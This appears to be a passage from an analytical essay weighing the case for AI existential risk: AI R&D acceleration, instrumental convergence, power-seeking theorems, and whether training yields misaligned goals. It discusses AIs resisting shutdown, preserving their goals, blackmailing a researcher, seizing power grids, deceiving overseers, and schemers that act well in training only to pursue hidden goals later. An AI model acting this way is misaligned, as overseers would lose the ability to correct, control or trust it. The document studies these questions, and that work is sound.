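The length grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every five months. LeCun's formula fails here because it assumes that mistakes are never corrected. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault, as a human programmer does.

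The exact lengths should be treated with caution. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes many of the tasks as unrealistic and the set as uneven. Of its 170 tasks, 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and only seven are complex AI research problems that take at least eight hours. An estimate of 12 hours therefore relies on far fewer examples than an estimate of a few minutes. But even a large error would not undo the trend. If the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were three hours, the length would still have grown 45-fold.

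A result in mathematics also counts against the view that language models only recombine what people have written. Alexander notes that by October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had ranked it among the most important open problems in their field.

Newport could reasonably answer that these systems are more than enlarged language models. Since o1, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason through a problem before answering, and agents can also run programs and look things up. But this makes his claim about scaling less relevant to premise 1, because the companies are not relying on scale alone. Part of LeCun's objection holds up better. Software and mathematics consist of symbols, and a computer can check the answers, so success there is weak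 evidence of progress in physical skills or subjects without such checks.

### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Good's argument shows that AI could help build better AI. Progress might still not accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Suppose that researchers have some measure of AI ability, such as the length of task in the table above. Each time ability doubles, the AI speeds up research by a factor *s*, and the next doubling takes *d* times as much work. The next doubling then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before. If the first takes a time *T*, the sequence is

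*T*, *T*(*d*/*s*), *T*(*d*/*s*)², …

When *s* is larger than *d*, each doubling takes less time than the last. With *T* at 12 months, *s* at 2 and *d* at 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would take a total of *T*/(1 − *d*/*s*), or four years. No real process can do that, so something must eventually slow it down, but ability could rise a very long way first. When *s* and *d* are equal, every doubling takes a year. When *d* is larger, say 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the feedback fades even though the AI is still helping.

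The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that gains from AI self-improvement are more likely to fade. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. He cites economists who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings.

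These findings are good evidence that *d* is greater than 1, but they don't settle whether it is greater than *s*. Chips kept improving at a nearly constant rate for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers, and in an intelligence explosion AI itself would supply the extra researchers.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks bears on *s*. Research consists of many activities, and speeding up some of them leaves the others as they were. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot go any faster, and AI does the rest *x* times as fast, the whole speeds up by

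1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*x*).

If half the work cannot be sped up, AI that does the other half ten times as fast gives a total speed-up of about 1.8. AI that does it a thousand times as fast gives just under 2, and no improvement can take the total past 2. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used similar reasoning in 2026 to estimate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers, since a company that writes code much faster may still have to wait for the rest of its work. An explosion could therefore begin and then stall, as *s* drops towards 1.

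The bottleneck argument's weak point is that *f* can change. If choosing which experiments to run is the slow part, developers have a strong incentive to train AI to do that next. Shortages of computing power and factories are harder to overcome, because an AI can't make more chips by reasoning alone. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months. The results of such models depend heavily on how well research can make up for scarce computing power, which economists have had little chance to measure.

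### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence about *s* comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

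According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an index that combines Anthropic models' scores on many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3.

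METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic is progressing at twice the old pace with AI's help and would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life".

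Newport called self-improvement a rhetorical device in September. Two months later, outside evaluators reported that AI was already speeding up AI research by a measurable amount. This finding counts against his claim and against the idea that bottlenecks would stop the process early. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

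A single doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress is not yet evidence of an explosion, which would require the pace to keep rising. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing throughout, even if no faster than before, so nobody has seen what AI's help would achieve without that growth. Outsiders cannot fully check the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

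Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

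### Speed and breadth

Researchers who accept METR's estimate still disagree widely about what comes next. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The formula above shows how the predicted time can be so short. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the later doublings together take one more year.

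Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AI to need well over a decade to take over all human work. He argues that AI has improved largely because developers had ever more computing power to test their ideas, and that the supply of chips and electricity cannot grow as fast as a company can copy AI researchers. Cotra and Erdil would both have expected roughly the first-year result seen at Anthropic. Measurements over the next few years should distinguish between their forecasts, provided that developers let outsiders do the measuring.

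How quickly AI improves matters less to premise 1 than to the premises after it. AI would satisfy premise 1 whether it took three years or thirty to surpass people, but the slower pace would give people more time to study systems only slightly smarter than themselves.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and the group is unsure how closely performance on them tracks ability in the wider world. An AI that was superhuman at mathematics and programming but mediocre at strategy, persuasion and practical work would not be a superintelligence in the sense the argument requires. It is uncertain how long such an AI would keep those weaknesses, because it might use its programming ability to fix them. To do so, it would need a way to measure success in its weaker areas, and nobody has yet found one for many of the tasks involved.

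## Subgoals: why a machine might seek power whatever its purpose

A machine could surpass people at every mental task and still only answer questions. According to premise 2, it will pursue goals, and almost any goal will give it reasons to gather resources, stay switched on and take control. If that is right, the machine could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a hostile purpose.

### Many goals, similar subgoals

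The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defines in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and a subgoal, or instrumental goal, because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine might have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

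The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the common use of the thesis as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. Bostrom himself notes that it does not show how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. It rules out assuming that a very intelligent machine must be kind, but leaves open which goals training will produce.

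The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals call for many of the same subgoals. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals would need careful design to stop them from behaving harmfully. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is a robot whose goal is to play chess. It can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to resist being turned off. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources, and would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he reports that some audience members had stood up and shouted at him, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic.

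Bostrom lists five convergent subgoals: survival, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The second is the least obvious. If someone changed the pi machine's goal to counting grains of sand, it would calculate fewer digits of pi, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

Bostrom also attaches conditions. Survival is useful only for a goal that extends into the future. Software is easy to copy, so a particular system need not survive as long as another with the same goal keeps running. Resources are worth acquiring only if they help the goal more than the effort of getting them sets it back, and a system that arrives after equally strong rivals may find nothing left to take. Where these conditions hold, the pi machine might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits. Bostrom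 expects its behaviour to change at once if it calculated that destroying humanity would produce more.

### Why hard tasks might require goals

Neither thesis shows that future AI will have goals. Yudkowsky expects it to have them because he thinks skill at hard tasks requires persistence. Soares repeats one of Yudkowsky's illustrations in a post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", the same sense in which Stockfish wants to win.

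Long tasks are full of unexpected obstacles. A research project may run into failed experiments, wrong theories and equipment that never arrives. An AI that stopped at the first obstacle would be useless, so training that rewards finished projects also rewards getting around obstacles, and sometimes the obstacle will be a person who wants to cancel the project.

According to *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a few simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease, but curing ageing seems to call for an AI that is "dogged, strategic, and goal-oriented". Companies have a strong incentive to build one, since the hardest tasks are often the most valuable.

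In the comments on Soares's post, one reader objected that it is possible to come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. The reply was that this changed the subject from whether a system can do such things without wanting anything at all to whether it can do them without wanting one particular thing. The reader agreed that the planning would need a goal, but said the goal would be to answer the question, not to destroy the world. Such a goal requires very little power and ends when the answer is complete. An agent can also be persistent within a job without persisting beyond it. A builder may overcome a hundred problems on a site and still go home when the client cancels the contract. Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from capable agents, and agents that finish programming tasks lasting several hours already show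 it. It gives a weaker reason to expect them to resist when a client tries to stop them.

### Hinton's carbon dioxide example

Hinton reaches premise 2 by imagining an AI that follows orders. In the September 2026 interview that Ma covered, he supposed that people tell an AI to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in, and probably did not mean for it to get rid of them.

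This is a useful correction to stories in which a superintelligence kills everyone because it has misunderstood an instruction. But an AI could know what people meant and still not act on it, just as a tax lawyer may know exactly what a legislature intended and use the loophole anyway. If the AI's goal is to make the carbon dioxide figure as low as possible, understanding people better mostly helps it predict when they will object. Hinton accepts that understanding is not enough, since he thinks the safety of a smarter system depends on whether it cares mainly about human well-being.

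He also expects an AI to protect itself so that it can carry out its task, and mentions a case in which an AI tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened that task. Even the very smart AI in his example could end up taking control. It might understand the instruction perfectly but find governments too slow and take over their power grids, which would disempower people without making them extinct.

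### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized the intuition about subgoals. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model consisting of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and prove which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

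Consider a machine with two possible actions. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other keeps the machine running and lets it choose later among three permanent outcomes, A, B and C. The machine maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the final outcome counts. Now draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution, for instance a random number between 0 and 1. Ties have zero probability and no outcome has an advantage, so each has a one-in-four chance of getting the highest reward. Shutting down is best only if shutdown gets it. Therefore

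*P*(staying on is best) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

If staying on leads to *n* outcomes instead of three, the probability that staying on is best is *n*/(*n* + 1), which reaches 99% when *n* is 99. This result doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Staying on is usually best because it leads to several outcomes, while shutdown is a single outcome.

The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of these shutdown gets the highest reward, and in the other 18 staying on is best. The general theorem uses the same kind of counting. It applies when the set of outcomes one action can lead to contains a copy of the set the other can lead to. Turner and colleagues apply it to the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids it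 can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unlike the game's usual score.

They define the power of a state as the best result a machine can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. In the worked case, with rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown gives an average of 1/2, and a free choice among three outcomes gives 3/4. But the action that brings more power is not always the best one. Suppose one road leads to three outcomes and another leads more directly to two of those three. The first gives more power, but it is the better choice only when the best outcome is the one the second road can't reach, which happens one time in three.

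Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove a real superintelligence would seek power. The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments where the machine can see everything relevant, but real systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Power in this sense can also be harmless. A robot that avoids breaking a vase keeps more options open, and the theorem does not establish when a machine's options come at the expense of others'.

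Its assumption about goals matters more. The figure of three in four depends on shutdown being as likely as any other outcome to have the highest reward, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose they make half of their machines rank shutdown first whenever a person asks for it, and the other half have random rewards. Staying on is then best in only three in eight cases. If they succeed with every machine, the figure is zero. Training could also raise the figure. A machine rewarded only for finished work would always do best by staying on while it had work left to do.

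A trained network may not maximize any fixed reward function either. Training strengthens whatever behaviour it rewards. A system that nobody tried to switch off during training may not have learned to resist, even if resisting would now earn more reward. The theorem shows that power-seeking needs no special explanation when goals are random. Its implications for a real system depend on how far, and in which direction, training moves that system's goals away from random ones.

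### Dominance as a product of evolution

LeCun and Pinker think such arguments project human nature onto machines. Human ancestors who won contests for food, status and mates left more descendants, which could explain why so many people enjoy power. A computer program has no such ancestry. The 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* applies the point to training, which scores a network on tasks such as predicting text and following instructions. The network's survival isn't part of the score, so training creates no pressure towards the drives living things have.

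Bostrom had replied to this kind of objection in advance, writing that a subgoal need not work like a psychological drive. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, but people file them because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with other things they want. A machine could seek control for the same kind of reason. The worked case supports him, since in three cases out of four a machine with no evolutionary history and no liking for power still does better by staying on.

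The objection therefore counts against the idea of an AI that craves domination, but not against the argument from subgoals. It does somewhat weaken premise 2, though. People usually want to live even when they have nothing in particular to do. A machine that did not value survival for its own sake would have reason to protect itself only as far as its tasks required. The 2025 essay points out that current systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. For premise 2 to hold, future systems would need goals that outlast a single request.

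### Gallow's weaker convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence will have desires and that they might be anything. He treats its desires as a random draw from all possible ones and proves that, in any one-off choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. If the choice is between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, random desires give no reason to expect the superintelligence to seize it.

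This is consistent with the worked case, because there the machine chooses twice, first to stay on and then among three outcomes. When choices come in sequence, Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. He finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards actions that leave less to chance, but none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such.

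Keeping options open can even conflict with staying alive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which guarantees survival and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. If Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to choose roulette, because that leaves more possible courses of action open.

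Two of Gallow's other points hold whatever the machine desires. First, a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but trying to become one would take too much of his time. Second, an action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly choose neither. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

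Gallow is right that instrumental convergence cannot show by itself that catastrophe is the default. But his finding about resources depends on drawing desires at random from all possible ones. Most such desires would not amount to any recognizable project, and no company would sell a system that had them. Companies want systems that produce profits, cures or working software. Money, computing power and time help with nearly all of these, so convergence on resources may be stronger for the goals developers are likely to aim for than Gallow's random draw suggests. Developers can also aim for goals that include limits, which randomly drawn goals would almost never have. Gallow thinks the question needs empirical work on what AI systems will desire, if anything.

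### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, to escape human control, but orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing, so a machine that had it could reconsider a monstrous goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be like AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go but has no information about anything beyond the board.

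Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved AlphaGo. The case for extinction risk assumes that this machine could realize that it can't win at Go if it is turned off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider that thought but would have no reason to accept it. A superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would judge both goals by the number of paperclips that would result. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. Häggström concludes that the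 argument requires only instrumental intelligence.

He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might promise the first machine a mountain of paperclips for adopting ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it found if the machine refused. The machine would then give up its original goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström acknowledges that his reply could fail if moral realism is true, that is, if some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants. A superintelligence might then discover that its goal was wrong. Bostrom answers that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality does not forbid an agent from abandoning a goal, because an agent that has done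 so is not failing to pursue anything it still wants. This weakens the claim that intelligent machines must protect their goals, but it gives them no reason to adopt kinder ones.

The strength of Müller and Cannon's objection depends on the machine's goals. A person who questions an ambition can judge it against other concerns, such as sympathy for the people it would hurt. A machine with a similar mix of goals might do the same, but one with a single fixed goal would have nothing else to judge it by. Systems trained on human writing may well end up closer to the mix. Müller and Cannon still accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

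### Limited and short-term aims

Power is of little use to a machine with a small task. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would delay the delivery.

The model Turner and colleagues use gives a similar result for impatient machines. A machine that cares only about the next moment compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the one state that would follow if it stayed on. If both rewards come from the same distribution, staying on is best half the time, instead of three times in four. Developers could therefore try to build agents whose goals include deadlines and budgets.

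Bostrom doubts that a modest goal is enough to stop a machine from seeking resources. A machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it could keep acquiring resources to check again. But he says this happens only if the machine has nothing better to do and checking has no relevant downside. Even a small downside can end the checks. Suppose success is worth 1, the machine starts with a 1% doubt, and each check halves the doubt but subtracts 0.001. The first three checks gain 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125, all more than they subtract. A fourth would gain only about 0.0006, so the machine stops after three.

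Such limits are harder to set for the work companies most want AI to do. A machine that runs a factory for ten years has a use for money, information and its own continued operation throughout that time. Its owners could divide the work into short tasks and approve each one, but they would lose much of the speed they were paying for.

One reader of *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, a 2025 post of supplementary material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objected that existing agents don't behave as the theory predicts. The reader wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to meet the theory's criteria, but doubted that anyone would predict it would hack into Anthropic to prevent its own retirement. This is some evidence that a system can be good at long tasks without giving much weight to its own survival. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because resisting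 retirement serves a system's goals only if the attempt has a real chance of success, and Sonnet 4.5 had very little chance.

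## Learned goals: whether training produces the wrong ones

A machine's subgoals, such as survival and control, threaten people only if its final goals leave no room for people. Premise 3 is that training will not reliably prevent such final goals. Hinton leaves this premise open, so the detailed case for it comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that training rewards good behavior whatever produces it, and that most of the possible causes would be fatal in a superintelligence.

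### Grown, not crafted

Many leading AI researchers agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI is "grown, not crafted". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that nobody knows precisely why a model produces one word rather than another, and compares making a model to growing a plant. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard points out that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

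*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Engineers had put every number into Deep Blue for a purpose. They could say exactly what each one meant and predict with some confidence how changing it would affect the program's play.

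Researchers can sometimes work out part of what a network is doing. In 2024 many language models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. The research lab Transluce found that several of the parts most active in a small model when it made this mistake usually responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but notes that the fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. A goal would probably be much harder to find than a confusion about two numbers, because it might have no visible effect until the system faced a choice that was new to it.

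### One behaviour, many motives

If engineers can't read a network's goals, they have to judge it by what it does. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a painting robot to explain why this is difficult. If someone trains an AI to paint a barn red, it might come to prefer red barns, or it might prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Most likely it would have a mixture of preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted and so earn the same score in training.

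These motives would lead to different behaviour if the AI became more capable. An AI that liked bright colours might repaint the whole town. One that liked approving looks might find that it could get more of them by deceiving the owner than by painting. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is similar. In their view, its many conflicting internal drives happen to produce friendly behaviour, given how intelligent it is and what kind of messages it receives. A smarter system with more control over its surroundings could behave quite differently. They therefore give great weight to experiments that put current models in unusual situations.

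### The comparison with evolution

Their main example of such a change is the human species. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, because they left more descendants. But people inherited a taste for sweetness, which in the wild usually came with energy. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* notes that people then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Contraception similarly lets people have sex without reproducing. In both cases people kept the preference that evolution had given them and used their intelligence to avoid the result that had made it useful.

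Yudkowsky and Soares add that sperm and egg banks offer the chance of hundreds of offspring, yet people do not rush to donate. They also asked people in an online poll whether they would pay one dollar to have one of their chromosomes placed in each of a million children. About 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents said no. A parent passes on 23 chromosomes to each child, so the offer was genetically equivalent to about 43,000 children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since many respondents were Yudkowsky's followers and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

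People did end up with some goals that most of them are glad to have, such as kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that kindness depended on accidents of primate history. Early humans needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a model of someone else's. That may be why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. A language model also has to predict people, but it starts without a humanlike brain and has to learn about pain from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to do the work of human minds without sympathy, much as a robot arm does the work of a human arm without blood.

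### How training differs from evolution

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, considers evolution a bad comparison for AI training because training directly adjusts each weight in a network, while natural selection only makes some genes more common than others. Pope (2023) notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that whatever the animals of one generation learn is lost when they die. In a later comment, he repeated his point that direct adjustment gives better control even over a system whose workings nobody understands.

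Some arithmetic supports him. The human genome has about three billion letters, which hold at most six billion bits. That is about one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify an adult's goals connection by connection. In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly produced a way of learning and a set of rewards, and that people acquire the rest during their lives. If so, training is more like an upbringing than like evolution. Byrnes adds that Steven Pinker belongs to a rival school, which thinks learning matters less, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Pinker on this question.

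Developers can also anticipate a harmful behaviour and penalize it before release. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* notes that evolution could not select against a taste for ice cream, because there was no ice cream when humans evolved. The philosopher Will MacAskill makes a similar point in his review of the book. Developers want a model to behave well in new surroundings, whereas evolution had no aim of producing animals that would keep maximizing their offspring in new surroundings. Developers can also test a model in thousands of situations designed to bring out its faults.

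*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to dog breeding. Breeders chose which dogs reproduced and what surroundings they lived in, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay argues that training should do better still because, unlike breeding, it doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. But selecting for one trait can also produce an unwanted one, as when breeding bulldogs and pugs for flat faces left them struggling to breathe.

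Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution but think the differences make matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that the genome's small size forced evolution to find simple solutions. Genes could not hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so evolution sometimes produced people who cared about honesty for its own sake. A network has room for an enormous number of separate conversational habits, so it could learn to sound honest in each kind of conversation without caring about honesty in general.

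This is a reasonable account of what a network could learn, but it gives no estimate of what training usually produces. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on the analogy with evolution instead of offering a theory that evidence could prove wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange behaviour in unusual conditions, which researchers can look for, but they do not say how much to expect or what amount would show that they were wrong.

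Training resembles evolution in that both reward results rather than motives, and humans prove that creatures produced this way can want something other than the rewarded result. The human case also shows that this difference is likely to matter once such creatures are clever enough to get what they want without producing that result. Testing does not entirely remove this problem, because developers cannot give a system a real opportunity to take over the world to see what it does.

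The comparison with evolution fails as a guide to how far an AI's goals will stray. Evolution could not adjust individual connections in the brain or prepare people for inventions that did not yet exist. It also never rewarded anyone for caring about reproduction as such, whereas developers can reward a model for reasoning about human welfare and acting on it. Even humans have strayed only partly. Many still want children, and a population of 8.3 billion is a great success in evolutionary terms.

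### Counting possible goals

An unpredictable goal might still be harmless, so to conclude that it would probably be fatal, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that goals which leave room for people are rare. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the usual reasoning. A superintelligence will have one of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny share of them are compatible with human survival. Without a good reason to think that training favours those goals, we should expect it to produce a different one. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the odds to those of a million monkeys at typewriters producing the collected works of Shakespeare. Asking only for the first act of *Hamlet*, and correcting the typing errors, would improve the monkeys' odds enormously, but they would still be hopeless.

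However, the chance of getting a safe goal depends on what training tends to do, and the number of possible goals does not determine it. Suppose a goal has 20 features, each with ten possible settings, only one of which is safe. Only one of the 10²⁰ possible goals is then safe. If training chose every setting at random, the chance of getting the safe goal would be one in 10²⁰. If it got each feature right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance would be about 82% (0.99²⁰). At 90% per feature, it would be about 12%.

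Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine learning researcher, made this objection in detail in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). They were responding to the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the counting argument was about schemers, meaning AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith had reasoned that almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, whereas a system honestly trying to do its task would need a fairly specific goal. By this reasoning, there are more possible schemers, so training should be expected to produce one, other things being equal.

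Belrose and Pope answer with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits. A function that fits all 992 examples can give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to any other problem, so a randomly chosen function of this kind would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 tries. By this reasoning, the network should have learned nothing useful about addition, but it learned to solve problems it had never seen.

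Networks that fail in the predicted way do exist. Belrose and Pope cite another experiment, in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fail on new examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training examples but did little better than guessing on new ones. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, found weights that got 98.5% of the new examples right, although many of the bad solutions were close by. So training does not produce a random sample of the solutions that fit the data.

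According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to give every possibility the same probability just because nobody knows which is more likely. That works for dice because manufacturers make them to land evenly. Elsewhere the answer depends on how someone happens to divide up the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" could give anything a probability of 50%.

The experiments are less reassuring about goals than about addition. Training seems to favour simple patterns, and ordinary addition is by far the simplest rule that fits the 992 examples, but several simple goals may fit a model's training equally well. For example, "do what the developers want" and "do what the developers will approve of" lead to the same behaviour whenever the developers can see what the model has done. Researchers trained one network on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand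 end. Instead of learning to get the coin, as they had intended, it learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so when they moved the coin.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a hidden goal that training could get wrong. They regard a goal as a convenient description of behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies would catch just as many if it were aiming at small black dots, and they think there is no fact about which it wants. Yudkowsky's argument can hold without such a fact. If someone throws black pellets at the frog, it will either snap at them or not, and the outcome matters to the frog however we describe its goals. Belrose and Pope themselves call it a major open question which learned patterns will dominate in situations unlike those in training.

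Their criticism defeats any attempt to infer near-certainty from the number of bad goals alone. This weakens Yudkowsky's case much more than Hinton's, which needs only a serious chance that training will favour the wrong pattern. But they go too far in concluding that there is very little reason to worry about schemers, because training can favour some patterns without favouring the safe ones.

### Knowing a value and caring about it

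Evolution could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because the concept is not innate and people worked it out only recently. A language model, however, learns concepts such as honesty and human welfare from text, often before developers start to train its conduct. Developers need only connect its behaviour to a concept it already has, which should be easier than creating one through rewards alone.

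Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human text helps, but not much. They argue that a model can predict what a kind person will say without becoming kind, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page in their supplement, adds that an AI that plays a grizzled sea captain does not become one.

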